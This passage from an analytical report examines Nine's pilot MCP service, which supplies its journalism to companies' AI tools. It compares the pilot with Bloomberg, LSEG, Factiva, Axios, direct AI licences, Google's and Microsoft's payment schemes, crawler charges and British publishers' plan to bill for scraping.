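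Microsoft could be an important exception because it owns LinkedIn. The charge applies to a whole corporate group, and any member's payments can reduce it if they support the production of news or relate to news that the group makes publicly available online. Microsoft could therefore argue that its payments to Nine for Copilot reduce a charge on LinkedIn's advertising. This argument would be stronger for the public version of Copilot than for one that only a customer's employees can use.

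A bank that buys Nine's journalism for its own AI assistant falls outside this scheme because it runs neither a social network nor a search engine. It therefore owes no charge and gets no tax benefit from paying Nine.

### What Nine can charge for

Copyright gives Nine the most leverage over large, cautious companies. A bank's lawyers might tolerate an analyst who occasionally pastes in an article, but they are unlikely to rely on fair dealing for an agent that retrieves thousands. A licence removes that legal risk. It can also restrict uses that copyright allows, such as building a commercial product from the facts in Nine's articles, but those terms bind only the customer who signs them.

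Anyone can use facts freely, which limits what Nine can charge for access to its news. If Brolga announces its depot sale to the stock exchange, the bank's assistant can read the announcement without going through Nine. Even an exclusive story loses some of its value once rivals report the same facts in their own words. Nine can charge more for analysis, for a searchable history of a company and for getting exclusive news to customers first.

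Nine can rely on copyright in dealing with OpenAI and Anthropic, but probably not on the bargaining incentive. Both companies also have a reason to delay signing training licences while the government considers a cheaper alternative. Corporate customers have less reason to wait, because none of the options made public so far would clearly let them use Nine's paywalled articles without its permission.

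## How other publishers and data companies supply AI tools

### Nine's claim to be first

Nine calls the pilot the first authenticated B2B MCP initiative "of its kind in the Australian market". Tory Maguire, whom Lagonsin quotes, calls Nine "the first Australian publisher to pilot this capability for enterprise subscribers". Maguire's claim is easier to defend because it compares Nine only with other Australian publishers, while the company's also covers foreign suppliers that sell to Australian businesses.

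The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs an exchange and sells financial data, offers a service that casts doubt on Nine's wording. LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI* lists Reuters News among the content on its MCP server, which customers can connect to their own AI applications. An Australian bank that connected to the server before Nine's pilot began would already have had authenticated corporate access to journalism through MCP. Nine could reply that LSEG's service is not "of its kind" because LSEG is a data company carrying another organisation's news.

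The closest rival with Australian newspapers is Factiva, a news database that Dow Jones sells to companies. Dow Jones belongs to News Corp, which also owns News Corp Australia, the publisher of *The Australian*. In January 2026 Factiva named News Corp Australia among the publishers whose articles its customers could use with generative AI. According to App Tracker's *Dow Jones Factiva*, a Factiva connector joined ChatGPT's app catalogue on 21 April, seven months before news of Nine's pilot. Employees of a subscribing company can search the Factiva archive from their employer's ChatGPT and get answers with citations and links.

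That is close to what Nine offers, but the listing does not mention MCP or whether the connector includes News Corp Australia's titles. API Evangelist, a consultancy that profiles companies' APIs, gave Factiva 0 out of 12 for an MCP server in July 2026. This is evidence that the connector does not use MCP, although an outside profile might miss a server built only for ChatGPT. Even if the connector uses MCP, Maguire's wording could still be accurate, because Dow Jones is an American company.

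Data companies also word their claims to be first carefully. In December 2025 the financial data company FactSet announced the industry's "first production-grade" MCP server for its kind of data. Five weeks earlier, LSEG had launched the first phase of its server through a marketplace run by the software company Databricks. In its headline, FactSet (2025) claimed a first for MCP "Sans Intermediary", which excludes launches like LSEG's through another company's marketplace.

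Maguire's version may well be true, but Nine has published no evidence for it. The national news agency AAP and monitoring services such as Isentia also supply news to Australian companies, and any of them could have given a customer MCP access without announcing it. Either way, the claim should matter little to a buyer, because MCP is open to everyone and a rival publisher with a decent archive and an existing API could build a similar service fairly quickly.

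### Bloomberg's Enterprise MCP

Bloomberg (2026) announced Enterprise MCP on 29 September as a layer on top of Data License Plus, which supplies Bloomberg's data to companies' own systems. *Bloomberg launches Enterprise MCP for AI data access* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Enterprise MCP covers more than 100 million securities and over 50,000 fields, each an item of information about a security, such as its closing price.

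Those numbers create a search problem, because a model can't read a list of 50,000 fields before each question. Bloomberg provides one tool for finding securities and another for finding fields, and both accept ordinary language. If an analyst wanted the price of Brolga Freight, the invented transport company, at the end of June, the request might go like this:

1. The bank's agent sends the company's name to the security tool, which matches it to the right instrument. Brolga might have bonds as well as shares.
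2. The agent describes the price it wants, and the field tool returns the matching field with an explanation of what it measures.
3. The agent requests that field for that security and date.
4. Bloomberg checks that the bank's licence covers the data, then returns the price with details such as its currency and exchange.

Each tool also limits how many securities and fields it returns per call. Bloomberg runs the access layer, and the bank keeps control of its agents, models and instructions. Nine will probably divide the work the same way.

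Tony McManus, who heads Bloomberg's enterprise data business, argues that "connections were never the hard part" and that preparing the data is harder. An agent that receives only the number 4.10 can't tell whether it is in Australian or US dollars, or whether it is a closing price or an offer. Bloomberg has an interest in this argument because it sells prepared data, but the argument also applies to Nine. Labelling an old archive with company names and correction dates could take far longer than building an MCP server.

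Bloomberg also supplies what it calls workflow skills, reusable procedures for common tasks. One retrieves a list of securities as it stood on a past date, and another traces revisions to a figure. Nine could offer a similar procedure for corrected articles, so that an analyst could compare the 9 am and noon versions of a *Financial Review* article.

Lagonsin lists prices, company fundamentals, economics and alternative data as the content of Bloomberg's service, but does not mention news. Bloomberg therefore competes with Nine mainly for a bank's budget. Bloomberg also has more say over the technology than Nine, since it leads the MCP interest group for financial services and has seats on the board and technical committee of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP.

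### News through LSEG and MT Newswires

LSEG's server is closer to Nine's because it supplies journalism. LSEG launched the first phase for Databricks users on 7 November 2025 (LSEG, 2025). By July 2026 the server also worked with Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini, Amazon Quick and applications that customers had built. Customers use it under their existing data licences, although LSEG is adding content to partner tools in stages.

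A bank can get Reuters News from the same server as company accounts, profit estimates and economic statistics. If an analyst asks why a company's bonds fell, the AI assistant can look up both the bonds and the news there. Nine can't match that range, but its advantage is coverage of Australian business, particularly mid-sized companies that an international agency may mention only when they report results.

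MT Newswires, which sells real-time financial news, runs a hosted MCP server that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. In Perplexity, a user adds the service from a directory and signs in with an MT Newswires account. No engineer has to build anything, which is presumably what Nine means by "plug-and-play". This method ties access to each person's login, so a large bank might prefer the employer-controlled sign-in described earlier.

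*Der Spiegel*'s server shows that a general news publisher can also supply AI tools this way. But the server is for the public, so it gives little indication of what companies will pay.

### Selling through Factiva and other business tools

A company that subscribes to Factiva gets articles from thousands of publications under one contract. Dow Jones shares revenue with publishers whose articles contribute to Factiva's AI summaries. The scheme covered nearly 5,000 publishers in February 2025, according to Axios' *Dow Jones expands AI marketplace to nearly 5,000 publishers* (2025). By January 2026 Factiva had licensed more than 8,000 sources for generative AI. A publisher can own several sources, so the two figures don't measure growth exactly, but they show that many publishers will accept a share of another company's subscription revenue.

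The drawback for a publisher is that Factiva has the contract with the customer and sets the rules for using the articles. Customers may not share content outside their organisation or train AI on it, and they may use the connector only with their organisation's own ChatGPT. Nine could set the same limits for its own service.

Dow Jones also sells news to companies that make AI tools. In July 2026 it agreed to include its newswire in Rogo's AI product for the finance industry. Roush (2026) reported in *Dow Jones strikes deal with finance-focused AI company* that Rogo's clients can now use stories from *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and two other titles in their research. The terms are private. Through a deal like this, a publisher's news can reach many banks at once, including banks that would never have bought a newspaper feed separately.

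The American news publisher Axios has a plan closer to Nine's. In September 2026, its chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, announced Axios Direct, which has separate feeds for three types of customer. The first is for investment companies, many of which already pay for Axios's coverage of deals. Peterson (2026), in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents*, reports that each company will pay an annual fee based on its size and the value of the assets it manages.

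That method charges customers according to how much the news could be worth to them. A fund manager with A$50 billion might profit far more from an early story than one with A$500 million, even if both sent the same number of queries. The method would suit Nine's customers in banking and fund management, but Nine would need another measure for law firms and mining companies.

Jones (2026), in *Data vendors are vagueposting about MCP prices*, complains that exchanges and data providers charge for AI access without disclosing how much. Nine's silence about its price is therefore normal for the business, and an Australian company negotiating with Nine has few public prices to compare.

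### Direct licences with AI companies

In a direct licence, a publisher negotiates with the company that owns an AI product. The contract states whether the AI company may train on the articles, use them for grounding or both. The publisher then provides a feed or opens its archive, and the AI company's users receive answers based on the articles. Nine's agreement with Microsoft works this way.

Several AI companies now have agreements with news publishers. News Corp licensed current and archived articles to OpenAI in 2024. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic made its first such payment in November 2026, under an agreement with the Associated Press (AP).

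Many publishers have little power in these negotiations. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) thinks lawsuits have slowed the market for training data, because buyers don't want to pay for something a court might soon let them use for free. In *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US Department of Justice argued that training on publishers' work is fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission.

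Pachal sees better prospects in charging for answers about current events. The Justice Department conceded that an AI output that reconstructs an original work might not qualify for the same defence. Publishers can also use documents from the case to argue that AI answers replace visits to their sites. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period". None of this binds an Australian court, but it could affect what American AI companies are willing to pay for grounding anywhere.

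#### Google's payments for contributions

Google has avoided the large fixed payments that OpenAI has made to publishers. According to Brooker's *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (2026), Google was exploring new kinds of AI partnership in June 2026. By September it was testing a scheme that pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini or in Google's AI search features.

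A publisher that joins Google's AI licensing program sees a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. Davies and Guaglione (2026) found in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that the dashboard doesn't explain how Google calculates the sum. Google decides which articles mattered and what they were worth, and the publisher can't check either decision. Publishers can leave the program at any time.

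Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the scheme has appealed more to small and medium-sized ones. That makes sense, because a small website has almost no chance of negotiating its own licence, while a group the size of Nine can ask for a contract with a fixed fee.

### Marketplaces and collective licences

If every publisher had to negotiate with every AI company, most would never reach an agreement. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is an attempt to solve this. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a process with four main steps:

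1. A publisher lists its content and sets the terms for its use.
2. A company building an AI product finds the content and licenses it for a particular kind of grounding.
3. The product uses the content in its answers, and the publisher receives reports on that use.
4. The publisher gets a payment based on "delivered value".

The post doesn't define delivered value, the detail that matters most to a publisher. An article could be valuable because it appeared in many answers, because it improved one important answer, or because users clicked on it. Microsoft also both runs the marketplace and uses the content in Copilot. A publisher would want an independent audit of the usage reports before relying on them for much of its income.

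Microsoft designed the marketplace with American publishers including AP, Condé Nast and USA TODAY Co. It tested licensed content in the consumer and workplace versions of Copilot and was adding Yahoo as a buyer in February 2026. The workplace tests matter to Nine because they show Microsoft is interested in supplying journalism to the same employees Nine wants to reach.

Yahoo is also the first licensee of a "Spotify-like" collective scheme, which licenses the work of many publishers under one agreement. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports that a publisher's payment depends on how much of its content the AI product uses and whether the product credits it. An article that only helped to check a fact might earn less.

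The choice of what to count can greatly change a publisher's income. Suppose an AI product retrieves five *Financial Review* articles about Brolga Freight. It quotes and credits one, uses another to check a date, and ignores the other three. A charge per article retrieved would count all five. Yahoo's licence would probably give the most weight to the credited article, and Google might pay only for that one. Nine would earn nothing extra from any of them under a flat annual fee.

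### Charging crawlers and stating licence terms

A publisher can charge for access by crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit websites and copy their pages. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for many publishers, began testing a service called Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can answer with error code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler's owner has an account and agrees to the price, the crawler repeats the request and receives the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher.

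This works only when the crawler identifies itself accurately. A crawler that imitates a reader's browser might get the page for free. The charge is also per visit, so an AI company could pay once, keep a copy and use the article in thousands of answers, unless the terms forbid it.

Publishers can also state their terms in a form that software can read. Under Really Simple Licensing, a standard introduced in September 2025, a website's robots.txt file points to a second file containing its licence. The licence might permit search engines to index an article, forbid AI training on it, and require payment each time an AI answer uses it. AI companies that choose to comply can then follow the terms of thousands of sites automatically, without negotiating with each publisher.

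AI crawlers can ignore the file's longer list of conditions. Stan reported SBS's complaint that they already routinely ignore robots.txt, a related file. DataDome, which sells bot protection, found that traffic from unwanted bots had grown by 124% in a year and scraping by 185%, according to Pachal. DataDome benefits from alarm about bots, but its figures fit what publishers have been reporting.

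Some publishers have responded by closing their sites to bots in general. Dow Jones now disallows them by default on its consumer news sites, including *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Editor and Publisher's *Dow Jones disallows bots by default* (November 2026). The policy supports its paid services, because a bank has less reason to buy a licensed feed if its AI tool can read the same articles for free. Nine has the same reason to keep crawlers away from the articles it sells through MCP.

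### Billing for unwanted scraping

A group of British publishers has tried to charge AI companies that never agreed to pay. By June 2026, they had added a "Search-Only Contract" to the terms of 31 websites, with support from the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. The contract allows search but prohibits AI companies from copying and reusing articles, and it typically sets a price of £500 for each article taken without permission.

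Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, explains how a publisher would collect the money:

1. It asks a chatbot detailed questions to show that the AI company has taken an article.
2. It sends the company an invoice at the rate in its terms.
3. If the company doesn't pay, the publisher files a claim in a county court for about £50.
4. If it wins and the company still refuses to pay, the publisher can send bailiffs to the company's British offices.

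The plan's main attraction is its low cost. A local newspaper could never afford a copyright case like *The New York Times*'s, but it could risk £50 to recover £500. Many small claims would also be a nuisance for an AI company, which might prefer to buy a licence.

The legal argument is uncertain. A court would have to decide whether an automated visit to a web page can create a contract, and whether £500 is a fair price or a penalty that the publisher can't enforce. Proof could also be harder to obtain than the campaigners suggest. A chatbot that gives the facts of a story may have drawn them from another newspaper or a site that had copied the article, and the contract binds only visitors to the publisher's own site. At the time of Ponsford's report, publishers had not yet tested the plan in court.

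A few successful claims could help Nine indirectly by making unlicensed copying look more expensive. But billing for copying after it happens is a poor substitute for selling subscriptions, because it brings in money only when the publisher catches someone and creates no continuing relationship with the people who use its work.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Who pays | What is counted | Who controls access | Does the publisher know the reader? |
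|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's own MCP service, such as Nine's | The employer | Nine has not said | The publisher, often with the employer | It knows the employer, and sometimes the employee |
| Aggregator, such as Factiva | The employer pays the aggregator, which pays publishers | Factiva shares revenue from its AI summaries | The aggregator, under its agreements with publishers | Usually not |
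| Direct licence | The AI company | Often a fixed sum | The AI company, within the contract | No |
| Google's pilot | Google | Contributions that Google judges significant | Google, until the publisher leaves | No |
| Microsoft's marketplace | The company building the AI product | "Delivered value" | The publisher sets terms and the marketplace applies them | Probably not, but it gets usage reports |
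| Crawler charge | The crawler's owner | Page requests | The publisher and its network provider | No, only the crawler |
| Machine-readable licence | An AI company that accepts the terms | Whatever the terms specify | In practice, the crawler's owner | No |
| Search-Only Contract | An AI company that accepts the invoice or loses in court | Articles copied | Nobody, until the publisher enforces it | No |

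A publisher can reliably see which organisations use its journalism only if it runs the service itself. Nine can therefore see when a customer's use is falling and adjust the price at renewal. But it also has to find each customer, negotiate the contract and provide support, work that Factiva or Microsoft would otherwise do.

Publishers can combine several routes. AP has supplied articles to Factiva, helped design Microsoft's marketplace and signed with Anthropic. Nine's customers already include Microsoft and its corporate subscribers. Like the Copilot agreement, any further licence could compete with the corporate service, so it would need to limit who can use the articles at work.

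### Money and usage so far

Public evidence about these services consists mostly of announcements. Bloomberg gave counts of securities and fields at launch, which measure what is for sale but not demand. LSEG lists the AI tools it supports but not how many customers have connected them. Factiva's figure of 8,000 sources also measures only what is available. The number of companies using those sources for AI would be far more useful to Nine.

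Axios comes closest to reporting a financial result. Cameron said in September that the publisher had already reached its 2026 revenue goal, with growth of between 10% and 50% across the whole business. Axios was only then launching Axios Direct, so the growth can't have come from the new feeds.

Microsoft reports that premium content "meaningfully improves response quality" in Copilot. This supports Matt Stanton's argument that AI tools depend on good sources, but Microsoft's post includes no scores or test method. Google's pilot must be producing payment data, since participants see a monthly figure, but those figures are in private dashboards.

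The clearest sign of demand comes from companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which scrape web pages and sell the content for use in AI systems. Their customers include investment firms and advertising agencies as well as AI companies. Pachal cites an estimate that values the market for scraped web content at about $1 billion. The estimate doesn't separate news from other web pages, but it suggests that businesses will pay to give their AI tools current information, and that Nine will have to persuade some of them to pay more for a licensed source than they already pay for a scraped one.
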